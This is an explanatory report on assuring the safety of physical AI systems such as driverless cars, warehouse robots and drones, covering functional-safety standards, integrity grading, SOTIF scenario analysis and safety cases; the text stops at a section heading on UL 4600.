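# Safety assurance for physical AI: standards, safety cases and real-time limits in vehicles, robots and drones

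## What is physical AI, and what does assuring its safety mean?

A physical AI system is a machine in which a learned model helps determine how the machine moves. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules that someone wrote. Physical AI systems include driverless cars, self-flying drones, humanoid robots and a growing share of the robot arms and trucks in factories and warehouses. A welding robot that repeats a stored path is not a physical AI system, even if it is dangerous.

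Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that such a machine is safe enough for a given use, and then keeping it that way. Engineers have long done this for brakes, presses and aircraft controls. They mostly assume that someone has specified what the control system should do, and that danger arises when hardware breaks or software departs from the specification. These assumptions fit a learned model badly, because nobody has specified what it should output for every possible camera image. The model also has to produce its output while the machine is moving.

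### From sensor to motor

All these machines run a control loop in which they sense, decide and act at a fixed or bounded rate. In a driverless car, cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) feed software that works out where the car is, what surrounds it and what other road users will probably do next. The software then chooses a manoeuvre, plans a path and turns it into steering, braking and drive commands. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets rules for approving driverless vehicles in the EU, sorts this work by timescale. Operational functions, such as braking for a sudden hazard, run over milliseconds, and tactical functions, such as choosing a lane or overtaking, run over seconds.

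A robot arm has a shorter chain. In the experiments of *StairVLA* (2026), a six-jointed arm has one camera above the table and one on its wrist. Both images, a typed instruction and the arm's current state go into a vision-language-action model (VLA), a learned controller that turns images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. Here the model outputs a target position for the gripper. Conventional code converts that target into joint angles (inverse kinematics) and caps each step at 5 cm of travel and each joint at 25 degrees a second. The loop runs at 8 or 20 Hz (cycles a second), depending on the task, so the travel cap alone would permit 0.4 metres a second at 8 Hz and 1 metre a second at 20 Hz.

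A drone with several rotors nests its control loops more tightly. A planner picks a path, a controller turns the path into tilt and thrust, and an inner loop reads the motion sensors and keeps correcting the speed of each motor. Without those corrections, the drone tumbles. Bad sensor data can have the same effect. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots, cars and drones, lists attacks that falsify a drone's velocity readings until it becomes unstable and crashes.

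Learned models can handle different parts of this chain. In the most limited arrangement, a model handles only perception, labeling the objects in view, and conventional code does the planning. A model can also propose the path, which a conventional controller then follows. In end-to-end driving models and VLAs, one model handles everything from camera input to control command. Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* concludes that risk depends on the model's role, its surroundings and the safeguards around it, so nobody can judge the model on its own. The model's role also affects what engineers can check. A conventional planner receives a list of objects that they can inspect and test, but a system that uses one network from camera to command may have no such list.

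Designers usually split the learned part into layers that run at different speeds. The reason, according to *Helix*, in which the American robot maker Figure announced its first humanoid controller, is that models that understand images and language are general but slow, while learned motion controllers are fast but narrow. The slow layer therefore passes a goal to the fast layer, which turns it into movement. The table gives rates for four robot systems. The rates for the first Helix come from *Leap-VLA* (2026), a paper on fast robot control, and the rates for its successor come from Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*. *NebulaVLA* (2026) describes a two-layer research model, and *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) is a simulated test of how well VLAs cope with changes in the robot's set-up.

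| System | Slow layer: scene, language, plan | Motion layer | Innermost layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 Hz | 200 Hz | – |
| Helix 02 | "slowly", no rate given | 200 Hz | 1,000 Hz |
| NebulaVLA | about 10 Hz | about 20 Hz | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-RIG, 20 Hz setting | one run per 0.4 s | 20 Hz | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT in LIBERO-RIG, 5 Hz setting | one run per 1.6 s | 5 Hz | – |

In the last two rows, a single model has what *LIBERO-RIG* calls two clocks. The network outputs a batch of eight actions, and the arm carries out all eight before the network runs again. The arm still checks its own position at every step, but no new camera image affects the plan until the batch is finished. A "20 Hz" robot of this kind therefore makes a new plan from camera images only 2.5 times a second, and at the 5 Hz setting it does so less than once a second.

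Quoted rates can also be targets rather than measurements. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a real robot arm whose model ran on a remote computer and sent ten actions at a time. At the intended 30 Hz, ten actions would take a third of a second. In tests the arm reached only 18.5 to 19.9 Hz, so ten actions took just over half a second.

Robots have usually had learned models only in the slow upper layers of control, with hand-written, well-understood code beneath them, but the lower layers can be learned too. According to Figure, the 1,000 Hz layer of Helix 02, which keeps the humanoid upright, is a trained network that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure is describing its own product, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* points out that the company published neither error rates nor the number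 of attempts. Even so, anyone assuring a robot built this way can no longer rely on a conventional balance controller in the lowest layer.

### The basic terms, on one warehouse robot

For example, a low driverless truck might carry shelves around a warehouse where people also walk. It must not strike a worker. The standard ISO 3691-4 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2023) covers such machines and counts autonomous mobile robots among "driverless industrial trucks". Here, a learned model chooses the truck's path and speed from camera images.

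The harm here is injury to a worker. A hazard is a potential source of harm, in this case the truck driving on towards a spot where a person may be standing. If the aisle is empty, the hazard still exists but no harm follows. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles whose terms also work well here, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (ISO, 2022). Driving more slowly reduces both, because the truck has more time to stop and hits less hard if it doesn't.

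No moving machine has zero risk, so rules refer to "unreasonable" risk, which ISO and the European Commission define differently. ISO considers a risk unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. The Commission considers it unreasonable if it is higher than with a human driver in a comparable service. The Commission's definition is easier to measure, but it stipulates that being no worse than people is good enough, which ISO's definition leaves open.

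A safety function is a machine function whose failure can immediately raise the risk, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work that follows the general machinery standard ISO 12100. The truck's detection of people and its braking are safety functions, but its route optimiser is not, because a failure there only makes the shelves arrive late. Each safety function gets an integrity level, a grade that sets how strictly engineers must build it. The previous edition of the truck standard assigns this grade according to the hazards associated with each function, as the testing company TÜV Rheinland (2021) shows. The next section explains the grading method.

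The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions the maker designed the system to operate in. For the truck, these might be a dry, level floor, indoor lighting and a top speed. ISO counts the machine's own state among these conditions, including its speed and computing capacity, so a truck with an overloaded processor may be outside its ODD even if it hasn't moved.

Some parts of the system are there only to detect and handle problems. A monitor checks the learned model, its inputs or its outputs while the truck is running. For example, it might compare the commanded speed with the free distance reported by a laser scanner. A fallback controller is simpler, has been verified by engineers in advance, and takes over when the monitor triggers it. On the truck, it could be a few lines of code that brake in a straight line. This whole arrangement is called runtime assurance. A related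 idea is a governance layer, which checks proposed actions against explicit rules; designers have to decide where in the system to put it.

The fallback controller is designed to bring the machine to a minimal risk condition, the stable state it must reach when it cannot continue safely. For the truck, that is a standstill with the brake on. Definitions have varied on whether the machine must stop. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, records a January wording that required only a state with the least likelihood of collision, and a June wording that required a "stable, stopped condition". The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". Drafting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation, describe the expected outcome as a full stop with the parking brake on, but leave open whether the vehicle stops in its lane, on the shoulder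 or in the nearest parking space. The location matters because a truck that stops across a fire exit creates a new hazard.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The truck's safety case might start with the claim that it will not strike workers in a particular warehouse, supported by narrower claims about detection, braking and speed, each with its own test results. Because the argument depends on conditions in that warehouse, taller shelves or a night shift in dimmer light could invalidate it even if the truck hasn't changed.

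### A fault, or a wrong model

The truck can hit someone in two different ways. In one, a brake jams or a cable works loose. The European Commission defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a failure as the end of some intended behaviour. A technician can find the broken part and replace it.

In the other, every part works as designed. A worker in a dark coat crouches beside a pallet, the model classifies the shape as cargo, and the truck drives on. ISO calls this a performance insufficiency, a limit of technical capability that contributes to dangerous behaviour when a triggering condition (here the coat and the crouch) activates it. ISO's example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard unnecessarily. A related category, insufficiency of specification, covers gaps in the written requirements, such as a failure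 to consider crouching workers.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for cars, assumes that the intended function is safe and covers faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise without such faults, under the heading "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). ISO says this is particularly relevant to machine learning.

The distinction between faults and insufficiencies is not always clear. ISO acknowledges that an insufficiency could be considered a systematic fault, but separates the two because their countermeasures differ. The EU regulation's definition of "malfunctioning behaviour" includes behaviour that is unintended relative to the design, so a missed pedestrian could arguably count as either.

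Faults and model errors still need different countermeasures. A second scanner protects against a broken one, but a second copy of the same model, given the same image, will make the same mistake. Stanford Law School describes a case close to the running example, in which a pallet blocks the one camera view that both the driving model and the layer checking it depend on, so the check may confirm the error. Faults also tend to leave traces, such as a dead signal or an impossible value, whereas a wrong classification has the same format as a correct one.

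*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident in San Francisco in which a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a street. According to the paper, the perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner then began to pull over when the taxi should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is normally the cautious choice, but a planner can reliably choose a safe response only if the perception software has classified the situation correctly.

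### Why a movement cannot be taken back

A company that runs a chatbot can hold an answer until a filter or a person has checked it, and the user only waits a little longer. A moving machine cannot wait for a reviewer, because it will have carried out the proposed action by the time the reviewer has read it. At an illustrative speed of 1.5 metres a second, the warehouse truck travels 60 cm in the 0.4 seconds between decisions at the faster OpenVLA-OFT setting in the table, and 2.4 metres in the 1.6 seconds at the slower one.

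Withholding a command does not help much either, because a moving machine can still cause harm without one. The arm in *StairVLA* waits when its batch of actions runs out, which is harmless over a table. But a loaded truck keeps rolling until something brakes it, and a drone falls if its motors get no commands. A reviewer who wants time to think therefore needs a separate mechanism that first brings the machine to a safe state. A later section calculates the distance this takes.

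Both text and physical actions can have irreversible effects. Nobody can unread a harmful text. Many physical actions can be reversed, as when a robot fetches a box it put on the wrong shelf, but contact with a body, broken goods and spilled chemicals cannot be undone. For this reason, Feng and colleagues treat recovery as a separate requirement from robustness. They add that physical dynamics can amplify an error before anything corrects it, as when a small misstep becomes a fall.

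The same survey explains why filters built for text do not carry over to physical AI. A filter that checks only language would allow "put the box on the shelf" because it contains no objectionable words. But whether the action is dangerous depends on whether somebody's hand is on the shelf, how heavy the box is and how fast the robot's arm moves.

### The three tasks of assurance

Reviewing an accident afterwards comes too late for the person it injured, so assurance has to begin before release and continue throughout the machine's use. The maker argues before release that the machine is acceptably safe, safeguards it during operation, and learns from what happens in the field. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless vehicles in June 2026, and they focus mainly on the argument before release and on learning from the field. UN News' *New global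 rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, run an audited safety management system over its whole life, and monitor and report its performance once it is on the road. The system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the draft as relying more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. A fixed test is easy to apply but also easy to prepare for, and a model can pass every listed scenario and still fail on the crouching worker. A safety case can address what the tests leave out, but only if its assessors can find the gaps in its argument.

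Monitors and fallback controllers guard the system during operation. According to Stanford Law School, a defined safe response may consist of slowing down, stopping, asking a person for help or switching to a simpler controller. The school also warns that a human supervisor offers little protection without the time, information or authority to step in. When a system makes decisions several times a second, the supervisor will often lack the time.

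Use in the field then reveals hazards that nobody foresaw. ISO added a chapter on the operation phase when it turned its 2019 specification on SOTIF into the full standard of 2022, and the UN rules require vehicles to record safety-relevant data. Stanford Law School argues that near misses deserve as much attention as accidents because they reveal a hazard before anyone gets hurt. If the warehouse truck brakes late for a crouching worker and stops ten centimetres short, the event is evidence against a claim in the safety case, even though nobody files an injury report. The maker can respond by retraining the model on such scenes, but that changes the controller, so the maker then has to repeat the tests and decide again whether the original argument still holds.

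## What do functional-safety standards require, and where do learned models fail to fit?

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly, including when part of that system fails. IEC 61508 is the general standard. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of testing methods for machine learning, explains that ISO 26262 adapts IEC 61508 to cars. Engineers wrote both standards for conventional software running on hardware that can break. Two newer documents for road vehicles, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, address much of the problem that learned models add, but they leave some gaps.

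### From a hazard to a tested line of code

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, sets out the logic of IEC 61508. Engineers identify the sources of harm, estimate the risk from each one under normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce it until it is tolerable. They should first try to remove the danger through design, then add guards and protective devices (the step that includes functional safety), and only then rely on warnings to the user.

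Safety functions can fail because of random hardware failures or systematic failures. Hardware wears out at random moments, but engineers know roughly how often each type of part fails, so they can calculate a failure rate for the whole function and compare it with a target. A systematic failure has a definite cause, such as a wrong line of code, and can be removed only by changing the design or the way of working. Engineers have no comparable failure rates for programming mistakes, so the standards prescribe how to develop the software, with stricter rules at higher integrity levels.

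That development follows a V-shaped model. Down the left side, engineers break a safety goal into system requirements, then software requirements, then units of code. Up the right side, they test each unit, then the assembled software, then the whole system, each against the requirements at the same level. For an emergency brake, the goal of stopping for pedestrians might lead to a requirement that the brakes reach full pressure within a set time, then to a function that computes the pressure, and then to a test that measures the pressure. Engineers must be able to trace these links in both directions so that they can spot any requirement without a test.

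IEC 61508 also lists dozens of techniques for the code. They include limits on pointers and recursion, analysis of worst-case execution time, and structural coverage, which is the share of statements and branches that the tests run.

### One integrity level, worked through

ISO 26262 grades safety functions from ASIL A, the lowest automotive safety integrity level, to ASIL D. Below A lies "QM", for quality managed, which means that normal quality control is enough. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, reproduce the three scales behind the grade:

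- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It describes how often the car is in a situation where a failure would matter, not how often the failure happens.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

When all three classes are above zero, the standard's lookup table is equivalent to adding the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

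If a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian on a city street, the impact can kill, so severity is S3. People cross in front of the car on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. Nobody sits at the wheel and the pedestrian may have no time to jump clear, so controllability is C3. The three numbers add up to 10, which gives ASIL D. The other rows below vary the situation, with classes chosen for illustration.

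| Failure to brake for a pedestrian | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, nobody at the wheel | S3 | E4 | C3 | ASIL D |
| City street, attentive driver | S3 | E4 | C2 | ASIL C |
| Motorway, nobody at the wheel | S3 | E2 | C3 | ASIL B |
| Motorway, attentive driver | S3 | E2 | C2 | ASIL A |

Taking the driver away raises the grade by one step in both places, although the brakes and the software are the same.

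ISO 26262 also limits random hardware failures. At ASIL D, they should defeat the safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times an hour, or less than once in about 11,400 years of non-stop driving. The highest grade in IEC 61508, SIL 4, corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures an hour for functions that work continuously. Engineers calculate these rates, rather than testing for that long, by adding up the known failure rates of the parts and allowing for the failures that diagnostics catch in time.

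Suppose the car has to brake for a pedestrian ten times an hour, and its detector recognises one in 100,000 of them too late. The car then fails 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours. This is 10,000 times the hardware target of 10⁻⁸ an hour, but none of these late detections counts towards the target, because no part has failed. To bring them down to the same rate, the detector would have to recognise no more than one pedestrian in a billion too late.

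Missed detections don't fit the rules for systematic failures either. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes how BMW assured its first system that lets the driver look away from the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper gives the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and measure the distance to within 1 metre. According to the paper, no current perception system can do this every time, and intensive testing will always turn up violations. Under ISO 26262, engineers are expected to resolve every error they find, but a team can resolve a detector's errors indefinitely and still not know whether the next combination of light, clothing and posture will produce another one.

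### The assumptions that learning breaks

The older standards depend on at least four assumptions about software: that someone can specify it completely, that a reviewer can trace and read it, that coverage figures are informative, and that engineers can contain the effects of a small change.

Specification is the most basic of these. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) asks what the specification is for recognising a pedestrian. The left side of the V requires a complete answer, but a training set is necessarily incomplete. A written rule such as "brake if the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance" covers every possible distance, while a training set contains only its own examples. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), training cannot replace verification because the model is correct only with respect to those examples, and only as far as the learning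 method allows.

Even for ordinary software, ISO 26262 takes the specification as given. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that drives into a pothole at full speed. If the specification doesn't require the car to slow for potholes, this is not a malfunction, and the standard's process never produces a safeguard against it.

Partial specifications are possible, though. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of TR 5469 with its annexes, notes that it is hard to list every form a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. But it also cites standards for industrial safety sensors that define person detection by measurement, for instance by requiring a certain number of pixels to return a value within a stated tolerance. Such a requirement works with any technology, but it suits a sensor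 that must detect an object of a given size at a given distance better than a model that must predict whether somebody is about to step off the kerb.

Reviewers also cannot read most of the logic they would normally check. Engineers can inspect the code that runs a neural network, largely general-purpose libraries, under the usual coding rules. But the network's response to an image depends on its parameters, the numbers set during training, and no reviewer can read millions of them as a chain of reasons. In conventional safety software, each identified risk leads to a countermeasure that engineers can test separately. A team can add pictures of crouching workers to the training data as a countermeasure, but it cannot point to the place in the model where the change took effect.

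Code coverage figures can mislead when applied to neural networks. IEC 61508 lists 100% coverage of statements and branches among its measures, because an untested branch in ordinary code can mean untested behaviour. A typical neural network has hardly any branches, since it performs the same multiplications and additions on every image. One test image can therefore run nearly every line of the network's code and show almost nothing about whether it recognises people. Testers need to cover the space of possible inputs instead, and the Indian edition of TR 5469 says this can be difficult to do adequately.

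The standards' procedures do not anticipate how changes spread through a learned model. After a change to ordinary software, engineers analyse its impact, then re-verify the changed module and the modules it affects. New training data can shift any of a learned model's parameters, so an improvement on crouching workers may worsen detection of people on ladders, and the team has no obviously unaffected modules to exclude from retesting. Slight noise in the input, sometimes invisible to a person, can also change a classification. Even if nobody modifies the model, its training data becomes less representative as vehicles, clothing and road layouts change.

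Many existing functional-safety techniques still apply to learned models. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition reviews the techniques in IEC 61508 and finds that timing analysis, performance tests, black-box tests (which look only at inputs and outputs) and statistical testing all work for AI elements. Methods for dealing with hardware faults also apply, and research it cites found deep neural networks fairly insensitive to "soft errors", the bit flips that radiation can cause in a chip. Engineers can therefore use the existing standards to show that the processor calculates correctly and that the code executes the network as trained, but not that the trained network recognises pedestrians well enough.

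### ISO 21448: searching for dangerous scenarios

Engineers applying ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a fault, examine scenarios rather than parts. They classify each scenario by whether the developers know about it and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour. The examples are for a driverless car in a city.

| | Known to the developers | Unknown to the developers |
|---|---|---|
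| Hazardous | The camera misses pedestrians when the sun is low behind them | The model takes a man carrying a sheet of plywood for a road sign, and nobody has tried this |
| Not hazardous | A pedestrian crosses in daylight and the car stops | An untested street layout that the car would handle well |

Low sun and the plywood are the triggering conditions here. For known hazardous scenarios, developers can retrain the model, add a sensor that doesn't depend on light, or exclude driving into low sun from the operational design domain. Developers have to find unknown hazardous scenarios before they can fix them, using simulation, varied test drives and reports from cars already on the road. Once somebody has seen the plywood case, it becomes a known hazardous scenario, and a successful fix makes it a known scenario that is no longer hazardous.

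The aim is to make both hazardous areas acceptably small, not to eliminate them. If a hazardous event's severity and controllability classes are both above zero, developers must assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion. One common criterion is that the new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Another is a positive risk balance, in which the overall safety benefit outweighs any new risks. Each retraining of a learned model can make a known harmless scenario hazardous, so developers can't rely on the earlier classification of scenarios afterwards.

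For cars that drive without a supervising driver, ISO 21448 suggests translating an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into performance targets for its components. Werling and colleagues object that the standard stays vague about how to do this and only mentions the statistical methods it would take. They illustrate their own approach with a car that brakes when at least two of three sensors (camera, lidar and radar) detect a pedestrian. In a sample of 1,000 encounters, the sensors missed 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, they estimate miss probabilities of 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. The car fails to brake if two sensors miss the same person, so the probability is close to

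p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ = (2 + 3 + 6) / 1002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

That is about one in 91,000, close to the rate assumed for the detector above. Testing the whole car without looking inside would take around 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, or a hundred times as much data. This reduction in testing depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Fog can impair a camera and a lidar together, in which case multiplying their failure probabilities makes the car look safer than it is.

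They also dispute how the standards divide the work. They note that outside the car industry, a sensor's limitations count as part of functional safety. Keeping faults in ISO 26262 and insufficiencies in ISO 21448 makes teams run two sets of activities and keep the results consistent, and it can become unclear who is responsible for what. ISO separates the two by the kind of countermeasure each needs, but the case for a single process gets stronger as more of the car's safety depends on perception, because the same component then needs both kinds.

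### ISO/PAS 8800: requirements for a model and its data

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), complements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in AI elements, and concentrates on machine learning. Developers start with an assurance argument and safety requirements for the AI system, then choose an architecture, manage the data, train and test the model, and monitor it in use.

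Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, show what such requirements might look like. Their example is a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on certain roads. A perception module has to recognise whether the car is on such a road. The starting requirement is merely that the system use diverse sensors for this check. From it they derive measurable ones:

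- The module's accuracy may fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by 5 metres, the camera image is noisy or the weather is moderately bad.
- The module must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- The module must compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must alert the driver and start slowing down within 100 milliseconds.

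The numbers are a proof of concept, and their meaning depends heavily on how each metric is defined. At five outputs a second, the module produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 wrong outputs, but the same requirement permits only one false classification. Both figures can hold only if a "classification" means something other than a single output, such as a whole stretch of road. Two test teams that read the requirement differently could reach different verdicts on the same model.

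Because data partly serves as the specification, ISO/PAS 8800 defines a separate lifecycle for data sets. Developers write requirements for a data set, design and build it, analyse what could be missing, verify and validate it, and maintain it. They must link every safety requirement for the AI system to requirements for the data, in both directions. For example, if the model has to recognise pedestrians at dusk, developers must be able to show which images are used to train that ability and which are used to test it.

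TR 5469 describes such checks in more detail. Testers should ask whether the test data contain every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis, whether they include reasonable variations of each, whether there are enough examples, and whether the results stay stable under variations that a person would consider irrelevant. For labels, it describes a scheme where two people independently mark the lane boundaries in every image and a third marks a random 10% again. These measures restore some of the lost traceability, but they cover only the data, and nobody can guarantee that training on well-chosen images produced the intended behaviour.

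Under ISO/PAS 8800, the maker must watch for new risks after release, have a way of responding to them, and re-approve any modified AI system before it returns to the road. This links the standard to the field monitoring in ISO 21448. If the system misses a pedestrian in circumstances like the plywood case, the maker should add a data requirement, collect new images and run a new round of tests.

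ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the developer already has performance targets for the AI component. According to Werling and colleagues, the other two standards do not provide these targets for cars without a supervising driver. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the effects of outside AI elements on the vehicle, but not the development of those elements. It also does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, or give specific guidance for software tools that use AI. For the overall safety argument, developers also use UL 4600 and AMLAS, which the next section covers.

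Large language models are even harder to fit into these standards. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines them as parts of a vehicle's control architecture and builds a safety argument around one hazardous event, steering too late. It finds that existing solutions do not fully address latency (the delay before the model answers) or value alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what people want). ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to value alignment.

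### Sorting AI by class and by use

TR 5469 applies to machines in general, and it separates how well engineers can assure a technology from what they use it for. Its three classes concern assurance:

- Class I: engineers can develop and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. A simple linear function whose parameters an engineer has set by hand would qualify.
- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but additional methods can make up the difference.
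- Class III: existing standards are not enough, and no known methods make up the difference.

One component can have parts in different classes. The C++ libraries that a neural network runs on may be Class I, while the trained network is Class II or III.

The usage levels describe what the AI does.

| Level | Use of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Runs in the safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
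| A2 | Runs in the safety-related system, for example for diagnostics, but makes no automatic decisions |
| B1 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Helps only in development, and the resulting function makes no automatic decisions |
| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly |
| D | Lies outside the safety function and cannot affect it, because of strict separation |

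On the warehouse truck from the previous section, a learned path planner used alongside a separate emergency stop would be at level C if bad paths triggered the emergency stop more often. Only level D permits a model to keep learning once the system is in use.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition works through an example of a robot much like this truck. Cameras feed a neural network that estimates distances, and conventional software stops the motor if something is too close. Because the network is part of the protective stop, its usage level is A1. The example puts it in Class II because methods exist for each property the network needs, such as robustness to disturbed images. A network that detects pedestrians for a car gets the same classification for a similar reason.

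That reasoning is rather generous, because a method for testing robustness can exist without a particular network passing the test, or without the test being sensitive enough for the risk. For Class II at level A1, the classification table prescribes only an "appropriate set of requirements", which the developer has to work out. The scheme is useful for deciding where extra evidence is necessary, but a Class II classification does not mean that the AI is safe enough.

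### Two revisions still under way

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers developers information but does not bind them. Its planned successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, would add requirements. The committee deleted the original single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, on 6 May 2024 and restarted the work in three parts. Part 1 contains the requirements, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page, specifies that developers should use it together with existing functional-safety standards. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and its project record, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, lists 11 April 2026 as the end of the comment period on a committee draft. A committee draft is still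 some way from publication, and there is no public sign that any of the three parts had been published by December 2026.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is not finished. On 14 October 2026, national standards bodies began a twelve-week vote on the draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes. The vote runs until early January 2027. Other parts may be at other stages. Comments on a second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, the vocabulary, closed in March 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post by the testing company, predicted that the new edition would not appear before 2027 and would include updates for artificial intelligence.

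Those updates are unlikely to bring missed pedestrians under ISO 26262, because the draft of Part 8 still addresses hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems. As of December 2026, the 2018 edition is still current.

### Can the model stay unrated?

Because learned models fit ISO 26262 badly, a developer might try to keep them out of the parts of the system that are assigned an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Perception software often gets a QM (quality management) rating anyway when a driver supervises the system. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that some engineers take this rating to mean that the software poses no danger.

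In the hands-off example, the car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but the perception module wrongly places it on the motorway. The system offers to take over the steering, the driver lets go of the wheel, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The paper's hazard analysis under ISO 26262 rates severity S2, exposure E2 and controllability C2. These add up to 6, which gives a rating of QM (quality management), and the driver is responsible in any case for using the function only where it is allowed. The paper's ISO 21448 analysis of nearly the same event requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because severity and controllability are both above zero.

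The example shows that a QM rating isn't enough to establish that a function is safe, but not that such accidents are common. Abbaspour and colleagues assume, rather than show, that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptable limit. The function was also only one exposure class away from a higher rating, since E3 instead of E2 would have required ASIL A. They are still right that a low rating under ISO 26262 is no reason to skip the analysis under ISO 21448, and that if this analysis finds a hazard in an AI component, ISO/PAS 8800 applies as well.

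Other designs deliberately assign no ASIL to the model and put the integrity requirement on a separate guard. Werling and colleagues describe this for a lane-keeping system. A violent steering movement is uncontrollable even for a driver with both hands on the wheel, so preventing it calls for ASIL D. A simple limiter on the steering force can do that without recognising anything in the camera image. The model can still let the car drift gently out of its lane, but the driver can correct that, so the model is rated QM. Developers then use road tests to show that these gentle errors are acceptably rare, for example one in 1,000 hours.

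Here the driver is expected to catch the errors that the guard lets through. Werling and colleagues conclude that this arrangement no longer works once the driver may look away, because nobody is left to catch those errors. For example, a driverless car that steers gently towards a pedestrian stays within every limit on steering force, so the guard would not stop it.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because developers can analyse an unrated model for hazards and also put a guard in front of it. They need the analysis to know what the guard has to catch. Whether the guard is sufficient depends on whether it can detect the danger without a learned model of its own. Excessive steering force is easy to measure. On the warehouse truck, a laser scanner can detect an object within the stopping distance without having to distinguish a worker from a crate. But a guard that has to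 distinguish a pedestrian who is waiting from one who is about to cross needs the same kind of perception as the model it guards, so the ASIL D requirement still falls on a learned model.

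## How is a safety case built for a self-driving vehicle?

A manufacturer that follows ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 produces many hazard analyses, test reports and design documents. The safety case explains why the vehicle as a whole is safe enough to put on the road, which none of those documents does.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

The top claim of a safety case might be that a driverless taxi is acceptably safe to carry passengers in one particular city. The claim's context specifies the operational design domain, the software version and the meaning of "acceptably safe". Engineers split the claim into narrower ones until they can support each with evidence. The argument is their explanation of why the narrower claims together establish the broader one.

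Suppose one of the narrower claims is that the taxi stops at stop signs. It might rest on three others: the camera software detects the sign in time, the planner responds to a detected sign, and the brakes can stop the car in the remaining distance. Even if all three are true, the taxi could still run a stop sign hidden behind a hedge. An engineer who notices this may add a map of known stop signs, and the safety case then needs a claim that the map is up to date.

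A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of a safety case. Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as a video of a self-driving taxi running a stop sign would if the case claimed that it always stops. Others show that accurate evidence doesn't adequately support the claim. For example, tests done only in daylight are weak evidence that a taxi is safe at night. Defeaters can also discredit the evidence itself, such as the discovery that test images were mislabeled. A careful team records each defeater and either answers it or explains why the remaining doubt is acceptable. Recording defeaters gives reviewers more to check, though it may make the case look weaker.

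Engineers usually draw the whole safety case as a tree. This makes a missing branch easier to spot, but it doesn't show whether a test is weak or good.

### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 ask for

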